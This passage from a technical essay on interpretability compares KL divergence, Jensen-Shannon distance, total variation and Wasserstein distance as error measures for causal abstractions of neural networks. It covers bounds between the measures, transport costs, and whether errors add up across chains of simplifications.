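stays below 1 for every finite KL divergence. To derive it, multiply the sum of the maxima, 1 + TV, by the sum of the minima, 1 − TV. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the product is at least (Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))², and Jensen's inequality shows that this is at least e^(−KL). According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker gives the tighter limit up to 1.594 nats and Bretagnolle-Huber above that.

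When the KL divergence is large, neither Pinsker's inequality nor the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality limits total variation much. With the explanation's probabilities floored at 10⁻⁶, the AND network's KL divergence on (True, True) was 6.04 nats. The upper bound on total variation is then 1.74 from Pinsker and 0.9988 from Bretagnolle-Huber, but the true value is 0.488.

In the other direction, a small total variation puts no limit on KL divergence unless the explanation's probabilities have a floor. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the bound KL ≤ (2/η)TV² when every one of those probabilities is at least η. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model outputs), η cannot exceed 1/50,000, so a total variation of 0.01 guarantees at best that KL divergence is at most 10 nats. The relationship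 can be much tighter for real pairs of distributions. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the predictions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, before and after shortening its context, and finds KL divergence nearly proportional to TV². However, both of those distributions are smooth and come from the same network, so the result may not hold for an explanation that gives a single answer with near certainty.

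Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation limit each other without any floor. In nats,

TV²/2 ≤ JS ≤ TV ln 2.

The lower limit on the Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to each distribution and their mixture, since each distribution is TV/2 from the mixture. The upper limit comes from joint convexity. P and Q share a common part with weight 1 − TV, and the remaining parts have weight TV, so they contribute at most TV · ln 2. For the AND network on (True, True), a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.209 nats means the total variation is between 0.301 and 0.646.

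### When some errors are worse than others

Suppose a network always outputs 49. One explanation predicts 50 and another predicts 99.

| Measure | Explanation predicting 50 | Explanation predicting 99 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, network to explanation | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 50 |

The first three measures depend only on the probabilities, so they would be the same if the outputs 49, 50 and 99 were replaced with three unrelated words. Wasserstein distance also depends on a cost c(x, y) for moving probability from output x to output y. In this table, the cost is the numerical difference between x and y.

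A transport plan specifies how much probability π(x, y) to move from each x to each y. The amounts leaving x, including what stays in place, must add up to P(x), and the amounts arriving at y must add up to Q(y). The 1-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = min over π of Σ π(x, y) c(x, y).

When c is itself a distance, the same number comes out of a maximisation, called the dual:

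W(P, Q) = max over h of Σ h(x)(P(x) − Q(x)),

where h can be any function that satisfies |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ c(x, y). The left side can never be smaller than the right. Under any plan, the difference between the two averages of h is Σ π(x, y)(h(x) − h(y)), which is at most the plan's cost. If a plan and a function give the same number, both are therefore optimal. For example, let A, B and C stand for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Moving 1/4 of the probability from A to C costs 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. The function h(x) = −x also gives 0.5, because the averages are 0.75 for the network and 1.25 for the explanation. The distance is 0.5.

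The dual form of Wasserstein distance guarantees that if a quantity changes by at most k per unit of ground distance, its average under the explanation is wrong by at most kW, where W is the Wasserstein score. Total variation gives a similar guarantee for quantities with a limited range.

If every exchange of distinct outputs costs 1, the two measures are equal. The cheapest plan leaves in place whatever the distributions share, which is 1 − TV, and pays 1 for each unit of the rest. For other costs, Gibbs and Su prove that

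(smallest cost) × TV ≤ W ≤ (largest cost) × TV,

where the smallest cost is taken over distinct outputs. With infinitely many outputs, the smallest cost can shrink to 0, and the lower limit then disappears.

Because Wasserstein distance averages the size of errors, it can be the same for a small constant error and a large rare one. If the model always outputs 49, an explanation that always predicts 50 has a Wasserstein distance of 1. So does an explanation that predicts 49 with probability 0.98 and 99 with probability 0.02. The total variation distance is 1 for the first explanation and 0.02 for the second. Which explanation is better depends on whether a user would rather be slightly wrong every time or very wrong once in fifty runs.

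### Who should choose the cost?

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) let the modeller choose the metric that measures how different two of the explanation's states are. In one of their examples, the model has five variables, including gender and height, and the metric gives each variable a weight. A researcher who isn't interested in gender or height can give that variable a weight of 0. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of metric makes a crucial difference to how good an explanation appears.

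One way to score an explanation of a deterministic system is to compare its prediction with the system's result for every allowed intervention and every setting of the background inputs. If the two never differ by more than α, the explanation is an approximate abstraction with error α. For a probabilistic system, the score is the distance averaged over background inputs, for the intervention that makes this average largest. Users who care only about serious errors can instead measure how often the distance reaches a threshold β. With β = 10, the explanation that always predicts 50 would score 0, and the one that predicts 99 in one run out of fifty would score 0.02.

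For probabilistic systems, the measure of Beckers and colleagues is stricter than 1-Wasserstein distance, although Rischel and Weichwald describe the two as equivalent in their framework. It requires one translation of the background inputs to work for all interventions, whereas Wasserstein distance allows a new transport plan for each. Suppose a system outputs the result of a fair coin toss whatever the position of a switch. An explanation outputs the result when the switch is off, and the opposite when it is on. In either position, both output heads half the time, so the Wasserstein distance is 0. But if the translation matches heads with heads, they always disagree when the switch is on, and if it matches heads with tails, they always disagree when the switch is off. The measure of Beckers and colleagues therefore equals the full distance between heads and tails.

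Rischel and Weichwald object to choosing any metric on high-level variables. Doing so requires the modeller to decide how much the variables matter while still finding out whether these newly invented variables are any good. Their second objection, which led them to choose Jensen-Shannon distance, is that a modeller who knows the task well enough to choose a metric can test the model on the task instead.

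The point about invented variables is strong for scores that compare internal variables, such as V₁ in the AND explanation, but weaker for scores that compare only outputs, because the network's labels or vocabulary existed before anyone proposed an explanation. Choosing a cost can also require less knowledge of the tasks than the argument about tasks implies. A heating engineer may not know how people will use a temperature forecast, but may know that no use gains or loses more than $3 per degree. A Wasserstein distance of 2 degrees then guarantees that the expected payoff is off by at most $6 in every use.

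Total variation is the Wasserstein distance you get by setting all distinct outcomes equally far apart, so using it still means choosing a distance between outcomes. It treats all errors as equally bad, which is a sensible default for unrelated labels but a poor one for temperatures. When explanations form a chain, choosing a different distance brings the extra burden of making the distances at successive levels compatible.

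### Costs between words

Wasserstein distance is hard to apply to language models because their outputs are word tokens, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between tokens. Na, Na and colleagues (2026) argue for defining such distances in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They fine-tune language models on human preferences, with a penalty that keeps each model close to its original version. In their illustration, the original model sees a picture of a small cat and mostly predicts "cat", while one fine-tuned model prefers "kitten" and another prefers "table". KL divergence is infinite for both fine-tuned models and Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for both, but Wasserstein distance puts the "kitten" model closer to the original. In their experiments, a Wasserstein penalty also produced better responses than penalties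 based on KL divergence.

A measure of distance between tokens that helps in training may still be wrong for testing an explanation. Researchers often compute these distances from embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent tokens. *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that training places tokens with similar roles close together. But circuits often choose between tokens with similar roles. For example, a circuit might decide whether the next word is "Mary" or "John". Both are first names, so their embeddings are likely to be close. An explanation that predicts "John" whenever the network outputs "Mary" could then get a good Wasserstein score despite being wrong every time. Embedding distances also vary from network to network, which makes scores hard to compare.

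*SOL* (2026), which measures gaps between distributions of whole texts, states that token sequences have "no natural semantic ground metric". It therefore compares the internal states that a trained language model produces on the texts, so the geometry still comes from a model. For words, Rischel and Weichwald thus seem to have the better argument, unless the task makes some confusions worse than others.

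Numbers written as text are an exception, because the distance between two numbers is simply their difference. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests language models as predictors of household economic behaviour, notes that cross-entropy treats digits as unordered labels. Adding a training loss based on Wasserstein distance improved the models' predictions of numbers and probabilities, and lowered total variation by 7% to 19%. The distance should be measured between complete numbers, even if the model writes them one digit at a time. Compared digit by digit, 49 and 50 differ by 1 and 9, while 49 and 59 differ by 1 and 0, so 59 would wrongly count as closer to 49 than 50 does.

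An evaluator who is unsure which cost to use can start with total variation. *Geometry-Aware Decoding* uses embedding vectors of length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart and W is at most 2TV. A small total variation therefore guarantees a small Wasserstein distance under any cost with this bound. The choice of cost matters only when total variation is large, where it determines whether the errors count as near misses.

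### Learning an abstraction by transport

*Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2024) uses transport to find an abstraction map rather than to score one. Its method, COTA, requires the causal graphs of both models, a list of matched interventions, and samples from both models under each intervention, but not the models' mechanisms. For each matched pair of interventions, COTA looks for an efficient plan for moving probability from low-level states to high-level states. The plan shows where the probability of each low-level state goes, so it works as a translation. COTA then averages the plans, or the translations derived from them, into one map.

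Ordinary distances are of little use here, since the two models have different variables. COTA builds its cost from the interventions:

c(x, x′) = number of interventions − number of matched pairs that fit both x and x′.

A state fits an intervention if it has the values that the intervention sets. Suppose the low-level model runs from smoking to tar to cancer, the high-level model leaves out tar, and there are three interventions: do nothing, stop smoking, and force smoking. If the low-level and high-level states both have smoking, they both fit "do nothing" and "force smoking", so the cost is 3 − 2 = 1. If only the low-level state has smoking, the only intervention they both fit is "do nothing", so the cost is 3 − 1 = 2. The cost doesn't depend on the high-level state's value for cancer, so that part of the map has to be determined from the data.

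COTA adds two terms to the transport cost. One rewards spread-out plans, and the other penalises plans that conflict with the known relations between a model's distributions under different interventions. To test the method, Felekis and colleagues left out one pair of interventions at a time, learned a map from the others, and measured its error on the missing pair. They compared their cost with Hamming cost, which depends on how many variables differ between two states. The table gives the errors in Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) and Wasserstein distance (W).

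| Test | JS, COTA cost | JS, Hamming cost | W, COTA cost | W, Hamming cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking model, interventions on smoking | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| Smoking model, two interventions on tar | 0.249 | 0.229 | 0.135 | 0.129 |
| Larger lung cancer model, averaged plans | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Battery manufacturing | 0.379 | 0.220 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

COTA's cost works well when the interventions distinguish many states. With few interventions, the cost is almost the same for every pair of states, and Felekis and colleagues say this is probably why Hamming cost does better in two of the tests. The cost also seems to matter more than the rest of the method. In the first test, averaging separate transport plans that used COTA's cost gave errors of 0.013 and 0.011, close to the full method's.

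The two error measures sometimes rank maps differently. In the larger lung cancer model, averaging the plans gave a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.287 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.044. Averaging the translations instead lowered the Jensen-Shannon divergence to 0.263 but raised the Wasserstein distance to 0.061.

Felekis and colleagues also used their learned map to combine battery data from two laboratories and predict a manufacturing outcome. In three set-ups, their mean squared errors were 1.40, 0.19 and 0.80, compared with 1.86, 0.22 and 1.22 for the earlier method of Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, which needs fully specified models. In each set-up, the gain is smaller than the spread of the earlier method's results, so these gains are weak evidence of an advantage.

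COTA shows that a transport cost can come from the interventions instead of the modeller's preferences. It does not settle the dispute over scoring, because its cost relates a low-level state to a high-level one, while scoring requires a cost for predicting one output when another is true.

### Computing the measures on a full vocabulary

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three of the measures need a single pass through the two lists of probabilities, while Wasserstein distance with an arbitrary cost function involves every pair of tokens.

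| Measure | Calculation | Size for 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | one absolute difference per token | 50,000 terms |
| KL divergence | one logarithm per token | 50,000 terms |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | two logarithms per token | 100,000 terms |
| Wasserstein distance, exact | optimisation over all pairs | 2.5 billion unknowns |
| Wasserstein distance, approximate | repeated passes over all pairs | 2.5 billion pairs per pass |

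The single-pass measures require almost no computation beyond running the network. According to Felekis and colleagues, the running time of exact transport between n states grows as n³ log n, which is around 10¹⁵ steps here. The cost matrix alone would fill 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

Na and colleagues avoid the exact calculation with the Sinkhorn method, which adds a reward for spreading probability over many routes. A computer can find the best plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table, and the work per pass grows only as n². However, *WASD* (2026) notes that the transport cost between two identical distributions is no longer zero. For two identical fair coins, with a cost of 1 for exchanging heads and tails and a reward of half the plan's entropy in nats, the best plan moves 12% of the probability even though none needs to move. An evaluator who uses this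 approximation needs to subtract the cost of comparing each distribution with itself, or a perfect explanation will appear to have an error.

Many circuit explanations don't need the general Wasserstein calculation. If an explanation gives one answer y with certainty, only one transport plan exists, and the distance is the average of c(x, y) over the network's outputs, Σ P(x) c(x, y). *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) uses this simplification for number tokens, where the distance becomes the expected absolute error. The sum has one term per token, as total variation does. In *HouseholdBench*, this kind of loss added only about 1% to the computation. If both distributions are spread over numbers, the evaluator can sort the numbers and add up the gaps between the two cumulative distributions, each multiplied by the distance to the next number.

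When both distributions are spread over unordered words, the evaluator can keep only the most probable tokens. Keeping 1,000 tokens leaves a million pairs instead of 2.5 billion. If the discarded tokens have a total probability of at most δ under each distribution, and the evaluator moves that probability to any remaining token, the computed Wasserstein distance is off by at most 2δ times the largest distance between two tokens.

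## Do errors add up when one explanation is built on another?

Researchers often simplify a model in stages, for example by reducing a network to a circuit, describing the circuit with a causal diagram, and then deleting the diagram's weakest arrows. If they compare each version only with the one before it, they need to know how the separate errors combine. An error measure is compositional if the total error of two successive simplifications never exceeds the sum of their separate errors. Jensen-Shannon distance and total variation are compositional. Wasserstein distance is compositional only if the translations between models don't increase distances, and KL divergence is not.

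### Two air conditioners and a thermometer

Rischel and Weichwald demonstrate the problem with a model of a room. Two air conditioners, A₁ and A₂, each have a setting from 1 to 100, and a thermometer shows a temperature T from 1 to 100. On an ordinary day the two settings are independent and every setting is equally likely. The temperature depends on them as follows:

- If both air conditioners are at 100, temperature n has a probability proportional to 1/n².
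- If A₁ is at 100 and A₂ is not, the probability is proportional to 1/n³.
- If A₁ is not at 100, the probability is proportional to 1/100ⁿ.

The first simplification deletes the arrow from A₂ to T. The one-arrow model cannot respond to A₂, so it averages over A₂'s settings. When A₁ is at 100, it gives the 1/n³ distribution a weight of 0.99 and the 1/n² distribution a weight of 0.01. The second simplification also deletes the arrow from A₁ to T. This no-arrow model makes the same temperature prediction for all settings, and it gives the 1/100ⁿ distribution a weight of 0.99.

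Now suppose someone sets both air conditioners to 100. The three models predict these temperatures:

| Temperature | Full model (P) | One-arrow model (Q) | No-arrow model (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.830 | 0.988 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.104 | 0.0108 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |
| 5 or more | 0.129 | 0.021 | 0.0002 |

The errors below all run from the more detailed model to the simpler one, and the logarithms are natural.

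| Measure | P to Q | Q to R | Sum of the steps | P to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.086 | 0.139 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Total variation | 0.218 | 0.159 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| Wasserstein distance, in degrees | 1.794 | 0.365 | 2.159 | 2.159 |

The KL divergences of the two simplifications, 0.22 and 0.39, add up to 0.61, but the KL divergence between the full model and the no-arrow model is two and a half times that. Jensen-Shannon divergence also exceeds the sum of its steps, while its square root, Jensen-Shannon distance, is less than the sum. Total variation and Wasserstein distance equal the sum because both simplifications move probability towards lower temperatures, so their effects don't cancel.

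No other setting of the air conditioners gives a larger Jensen-Shannon distance for either step or for the whole chain. The distances in the table are therefore also the errors under Rischel and Weichwald's definition, which uses the intervention with the largest distance. With base-2 logarithms, the distances would be 0.24, 0.26 and 0.45.

Rischel and Weichwald mistakenly write that the no-arrow model in their example predicts a temperature above 1 in only 0.01% of cases. Their definitions give about 1.2%, with 0.99% from days when A₁ is not at 100 and 0.17% from days when A₁ is at 100. Their KL divergence of 1.52 agrees with the 1.2%. The full model puts 39% of its probability above 1, so a prediction of 0.01% would have made the divergence at least 2.9 nats. The error doesn't affect their argument.

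### Why Jensen-Shannon distance and total variation add up

The proof combines the triangle inequality with the data-processing inequality, which ensures that passing two distributions through the same channel cannot increase the divergence between them.

Suppose a first explanation simplifies a network, and a second explanation simplifies the first. Choose an intervention on the second explanation. Each of the three models then gives an output distribution in the second explanation's variables:

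- R is the second explanation's own prediction.
- Q comes from the first explanation. The evaluator draws one of its interventions that carries out the chosen one, runs the first explanation, and translates the result.
- P comes from the network. The evaluator draws an intervention on the first explanation in the same way, draws a network intervention that carries it out, runs the network, and translates the result twice.

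The triangle inequality gives D(P, R) ≤ D(P, Q) + D(Q, R). D(Q, R) is the error of the second simplification for this intervention. We still need to show that D(P, Q) is no larger than the error of the first simplification.

That error compares the network with the first explanation for one intervention at a time, before the second translation. To get from there to D(P, Q), the evaluator translates both results with the same map and mixes over the interventions that could have been drawn. By the data-processing inequality, translating cannot increase the divergence. Because of joint convexity, mixing cannot raise Jensen-Shannon distance or total variation above its value for the worst single intervention. The argument works for every intervention on the second explanation, including the worst one, which proves that

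error of the whole chain ≤ error of the first step + error of the second step.

For Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation, we can show the data-processing inequality by imagining a player who has to guess which model produced an outcome. A player who sees the raw outcome can always process it and then copy the strategy of a player who sees only the processed version, so processing can't make the source easier to guess. KL divergence also satisfies the inequality, as *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) notes, so KL fails here only because it lacks the triangle inequality.

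| Measure | Triangle inequality | Data-processing inequality |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | no | yes |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | no | yes |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | yes | yes |
| Total variation | yes | yes |
| Wasserstein distance | yes | only if the map does not stretch distances |

Rischel and Weichwald prove the result for Jensen-Shannon distance and note that any distance with the same properties would work. Zennaro and colleagues extend it to four versions of the error, which differ in whether interventions and outcomes are mapped up to the explanation or down to the low-level model. Both results are about the error on the worst intervention, but total variation errors averaged over interventions also add if the steps use compatible interventions.

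The guarantee requires the square root, which is easy to omit. Zennaro and colleagues define "Jensen-Shannon distance" without it in the appendix to their 2022 paper. Anyone who implemented that formula would compute the divergence instead, and in the air-conditioner example the total divergence exceeds the sum of the steps' divergences. The divergence still has a weaker guarantee. If two steps have divergences a and b, the total is at most (√a + √b)². In the example, this bound is 0.173 and the true value is 0.139.

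### What the guarantee is good for

Rischel and Weichwald want compositional errors because scientists rarely have access to the truth and instead ask whether a simpler model can replace one they trust. If someone has measured how well the trusted model matches reality, a compositional error lets scientists bound the simpler model's error without new experiments.

Rischel and Weichwald express this limit with their recognition game, in which a player judges whether an outcome came from the real system or from a model. Let e be the best possible average score against the trusted model, in bits, and let ε be the simplification's error in base-2 Jensen-Shannon distance. The best score e′ against the simpler model then satisfies √e′ ≤ √e + ε. For example, if the best score against the trusted model is 0.04, that model is at a distance of 0.2 from reality. If the simplification adds at most 0.1,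 the simpler model is within 0.3 of reality, and no player can average more than 0.09 against it. The bound holds only if the interventions in the simpler model correspond to the same physical actions as before.

Interpretability researchers can run the network, so they can compare the final explanation with it directly. This gives the actual error on the interventions they test instead of an upper limit. Adding up the errors from each step is mainly useful when running the network takes a lot of compute, or when different teams have checked different stages.

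A small total error also does not guarantee that every step was accurate, because later errors can undo earlier ones. Zennaro and colleagues give an example in which the first and last models share a mechanism and the middle one has a different mechanism. Both steps have positive errors, but the error of the whole chain is zero.

### When a translation stretches distances

Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, because moving probability from one distribution to a second and then to a third is one way to move it from the first to the third. But translating from one model to another can move outcomes further apart. In Rischel and Weichwald's counterexample, the translation keeps the labels of two outcomes but increases the distance between them from 1 to 2. Two distributions that each put all their probability on a different one of these outcomes are therefore 1 apart before the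 translation and 2 apart after it.

A change of units has the same effect. Suppose a system always gives 20 degrees Celsius and a first explanation always predicts 21, an error of 1. A second explanation converts that prediction to Fahrenheit without error. In Fahrenheit, the system gives 68 degrees and the prediction is 69.8, so the total error is 1.8, even though the errors of the two steps add up to 1.

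Rischel and Weichwald note that the usual remedy is to allow only short maps, which never increase the distance between two outcomes. For a random translation, the Wasserstein distance between the results for two starting outcomes must be no larger than the distance between those outcomes. If a translation stretches distances by a factor of at most k, the total error is at most k times the error of the first step plus the error of the second. In the temperature example, k is 1.8 and the total error equals this limit.

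This condition seriously restricts circuit explanations, because their translations often turn continuous activations into discrete values. In the AND network, output scores of 0.05 and 0 are close together but translate to True and False. If True and False are 1 apart, the translation stretches the distance by a factor of 20, and scores closer to the threshold give larger factors. The air-conditioner example avoids the problem because all three models use the same temperature scale. Total variation avoids it because it treats all distinct outcomes as 1 apart, so no translation can separate them further.

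### Where the extra KL divergence comes from

An exact identity accounts for the gap between the KL divergence of a chain and the sum of its steps:

KL(P‖R) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖R) + Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) ln( Q(x) / R(x) ).

The decomposition of KL(P‖R) comes from writing ln(P/R) as ln(P/Q) + ln(Q/R) and averaging over P. The average of ln(P/Q) is KL(P‖Q). The average of ln(Q/R) would be KL(Q‖R) if it were taken over Q, but it is taken over P, so the final sum, Σ(P − Q) ln(Q/R), corrects for the difference.

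In the air-conditioner example, this correction is 0.92 nats, more than the two steps combined. Temperatures of 5 and above contribute 0.50 nats of it. They are about 100 times less likely under the no-arrow model than under the one-arrow model, which is a log ratio of about 4.6. KL(Q‖R) weights this log ratio by only 2.1%, the probability of these temperatures under the one-arrow model. Their probability under the full model is 12.9%, so the same log ratio counts about six times as much when weighted by the full model.

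The correction is large when the second simplification further reduces the probability of outputs that the first had already made too rare. Suppose a language model reveals a password in 1% of its runs. A first explanation gives this a probability of 0.01%, and a second gives it 10⁻¹². The KL divergence is 0.036 nats for the first step and 0.002 nats for the second, but the divergence from the language model to the second explanation is 0.220 nats, nearly six times their sum. The second simplification seemed harmless because the evaluator compared it with the first explanation, which already gave the password almost no probability.

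Rischel and Weichwald prove that the gap has no limit. However small ε > 0 and however large K, some chain has KL steps below ε and a total above K. Their construction resembles the air-conditioner example. On the positive whole numbers x, let P be proportional to 1/x², Q to 1/x³, and R equal to 1/2ˣ. The log ratio between Q and R grows roughly in proportion to x. Its average is finite under Q, because the sum of x/x³ converges, but infinite under P, because the sum of x/x² does not. KL(P‖Q) is also finite, so both steps are finite but the total, KL(P‖R), is infinite. Moving P and R towards Q makes both steps as small as desired, while the total stays infinite. Merging all numbers from some large N upwards into one outcome gives a finite example, and its total grows without limit as N increases.

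### Conditions that limit the damage

The correction term stays under control if the log ratio between Q and R varies little. Let the range be the difference between the largest and smallest values of ln(Q(x)/R(x)). A quantity with this range can have averages under P and Q that differ by at most the range times the total variation, so

KL(P‖R) ≤ KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖R) + range × TV(P, Q).

In the air-conditioner example, the log ratio runs from −0.17 to 4.61, a range of 4.78. The correction is at most this range times the total variation of 0.218, or 1.04, which is not far above its true value of 0.92. The range is finite because the no-arrow model mixes in the one-arrow model's prediction with a weight of 0.01, so it gives every outcome at least 1/100 of the probability that the one-arrow model gives it.

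If the pre-softmax scores behind two softmax outputs differ by at most c for every token, the range is at most 2c. If the second explanation gives one answer with certainty, the range is infinite and the inequality provides no guarantee. Even a moderate range allows a large correction. With a divergence of 0.001 nats at the first step, total variation can be as high as 0.022, so a range of 5 allows a correction of 0.11 nats.

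For some families of distributions, the sign of the correction is fixed. In a one-parameter exponential family, changing a single number, the parameter, tilts all the probabilities in a regular way. Coins with different biases form such a family, as do normal distributions with the same variance and different means. *E-variables and tests of randomness for distribution classes* (2026) shows that if the parameter moves in the same direction at both steps, the total KL divergence is at least the sum of the divergences for the two steps. This applies to the password example because each explanation lowers the same probability further.

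If ten simplifications each shift the mean of a normal distribution by a tenth of a standard deviation in the same direction, without changing the variance, each step has a KL divergence of 0.005 nats and the steps sum to 0.05 nats. The final mean is one standard deviation from the original, so the KL divergence between the original and final distributions is 0.5 nats. For equal steps in the same direction, this overall divergence grows with the square of the number of steps. If the steps go in different directions, the shifts partly cancel and the overall divergence can be smaller than the sum.

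For normal distributions in general, a relaxed triangle inequality limits how bad a chain can get. Suppose two steps have KL divergences ε₁ and ε₂. *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) proves a limit on the total that does not depend on the number of dimensions. For small steps, it is approximately 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂). Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, find the largest total that is actually possible:

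ε₁ + ε₂ + ½ (w(2ε₁) − 1)(w(2ε₂) − 1),

where w(t) is the larger solution of x − ln x = 1 + t. For small steps this is approximately (√ε₁ + √ε₂)², the same form as the limit for Jensen-Shannon divergence. Two equal small steps can therefore give about four times the divergence of one step, whereas the earlier limit allowed eight times.

The total divergence can grow more than in proportion to the steps. Two steps of 0.1 nats can give a total of 0.498 nats, and two steps of 1 nat can give 8.14. Xiao and colleagues show that the worst case occurs when all three distributions have the same mean and each is narrower than the one before along the same direction. For steps of 0.1 nats, each variance along that direction is about 1.77 times the next. Simplification can produce this pattern if every stage drops a source of noise and so predicts a narrower distribution.

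These limits apply to work like that of Kekić and colleagues, who fit normal distributions to their systems, but not to the outputs of a language model. In the password example, the total is nearly six times the sum of the two steps, even though both steps are small.

### What small KL steps still guarantee

A chain of small KL steps does limit the total variation of the whole chain. Pinsker's inequality turns each KL divergence into a limit on total variation, and total variations add. If the steps have KL divergences ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ in nats, then

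TV of the whole chain ≤ √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2) + … + √(εₖ/2).

The direction of each KL divergence doesn't matter, because total variation is symmetric. In the air-conditioner example, the limit is 0.33 + 0.44 = 0.77, about twice the true value of 0.377. Applying Pinsker's inequality directly to the total KL divergence of 1.52 gives a weaker limit of 0.87, even though it requires a comparison with the full model.

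In the longer chain of ten normal distributions, each step has a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, so its total variation is at most 0.05. The total variation between the chain's two ends is therefore at most 0.5, and the true value is 0.383. To guarantee at most 0.1 over ten equal steps, an evaluator would need each KL divergence to be no more than 0.0002 nats.

A large total KL divergence after small steps therefore comes from ratios between probabilities, not from much misplaced probability. In the password example, the total variation of the whole chain is only 0.01. This reassures a user who needs approximate probabilities of ordinary events, but not one who needs to know whether a rare output is possible.

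### Adding errors inside one model

So far, each step has replaced a whole model with a simpler one. An evaluator may also compare one explanation with one network part by part, hoping that the errors on the parts determine the error on the whole. KL divergence behaves much better here, at least for text that a model generates one token at a time.

Let P and Q be the distributions that a network and an explanation give over whole sequences of tokens. Then

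KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ average over prefixes from P of KL( P(token t | prefix) ‖ Q(token t | prefix) ),

where a prefix is all the text before token t. This is the chain rule. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the preceding text, so the log ratio for the sequence is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over sequences from P turns each term of the sum into an average KL divergence for one token. The result is an exact equality, with no correction term, because only two distributions are involved.

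The prefixes must come from P, the first distribution in the KL divergence. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) stresses this point for training one model to imitate another, and it also applies to scoring. Suppose the network starts with token A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the explanation gives each 0.5. After A, their next-token distributions are identical, and after B, the distributions have a KL divergence of 1 nat. The first token contributes 0.368 nats and the second 0.1 × 1, for a total of 0.468. An evaluator who drew the prefixes from the explanation would see B five times as often and report 0.868.

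For long sequences, adding KL divergences can give a much better limit on total variation than adding total variations. Suppose the KL divergence is 0.0002 nats at each of 100 tokens, whatever the prefix. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to 0.01 per token, and adding these limits gives a useless limit of 1. Adding the KL divergences first gives 0.02 nats, so the total variation for the whole sequence is at most 0.1. This method doesn't work for a chain of explanations, because KL divergences do not add there.

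Similar results hold for causal diagrams when both distributions follow the same diagram. If each variable is grouped with its direct causes, the KL divergence over all the variables is at most the sum of the divergences over the groups. *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing* (2016) uses such results to test whether two such distributions are equal by checking these small groups. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) gives similar upper bounds for other measures, with the sum multiplied by 2 for total variation and by 1/ln 2 (about 1.44) for Jensen-Shannon divergence.

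These results compare the parts and the whole under the same conditions. Tests of a causal explanation usually apply a different intervention for each part, and then small errors in the parts don't necessarily mean a small error in the whole. Zennaro and colleagues prove that an explanation can have zero error for the effect of X on Y and for the effect of Y on Z, but still be wrong about the effect of X on Z.

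Three bits are enough to show this. Let X be a fair coin, let Y copy X, and let Z be 1 exactly when X and Y differ. The explanation has arrows only from X to Y and from Y to Z. It correctly makes Y a copy of X, but makes Z a fair coin whatever Y is.

| Intervention | Variable tested | System | Explanation | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set X | Y | copies X | copies X | 0 |
| set Y | Z | fair coin | fair coin | 0 |
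| set X | Z | always 0 | fair coin | 0.5 |

Setting Y leaves X random, so X and Y differ half the time and Z really is a fair coin. If X is set instead, Y follows it, so they never differ and Z is always 0. The effect of X on Z depends on the link between X and Y, which setting Y breaks. Zennaro and colleagues trace the failure to this feature of interventions. Each test takes place in a differently altered system, and the separate results don't show how those systems are related.

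They also prove that correct predictions for two causes separately do not guarantee a correct prediction for both together. For example, an outcome might be 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match. If only one coin is set, the outcome is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an explanation that treats it as pure chance predicts correctly for each coin alone. Setting both coins determines the outcome, and the explanation's prediction is then at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the truth. A circuit researcher who changes only one neuron at a time can miss an interaction in the same way.

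These failures show that testing only some of the relationships in an explanation to save time is risky, because a perfect score on those does not guarantee a low error on the rest. Zennaro and colleagues consider a reduced test that checks each variable only under interventions on its direct causes. In the three-bit system, this test covers the effect of X on Y and the effect of Y on Z, so the explanation gets a perfect score. Their full test covers every pair of non-overlapping groups of variables, with one group as the cause and the other as the outcome. An explanation with ten variables has 57,002 such pairs.

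## Should the score report the average intervention or the worst one?

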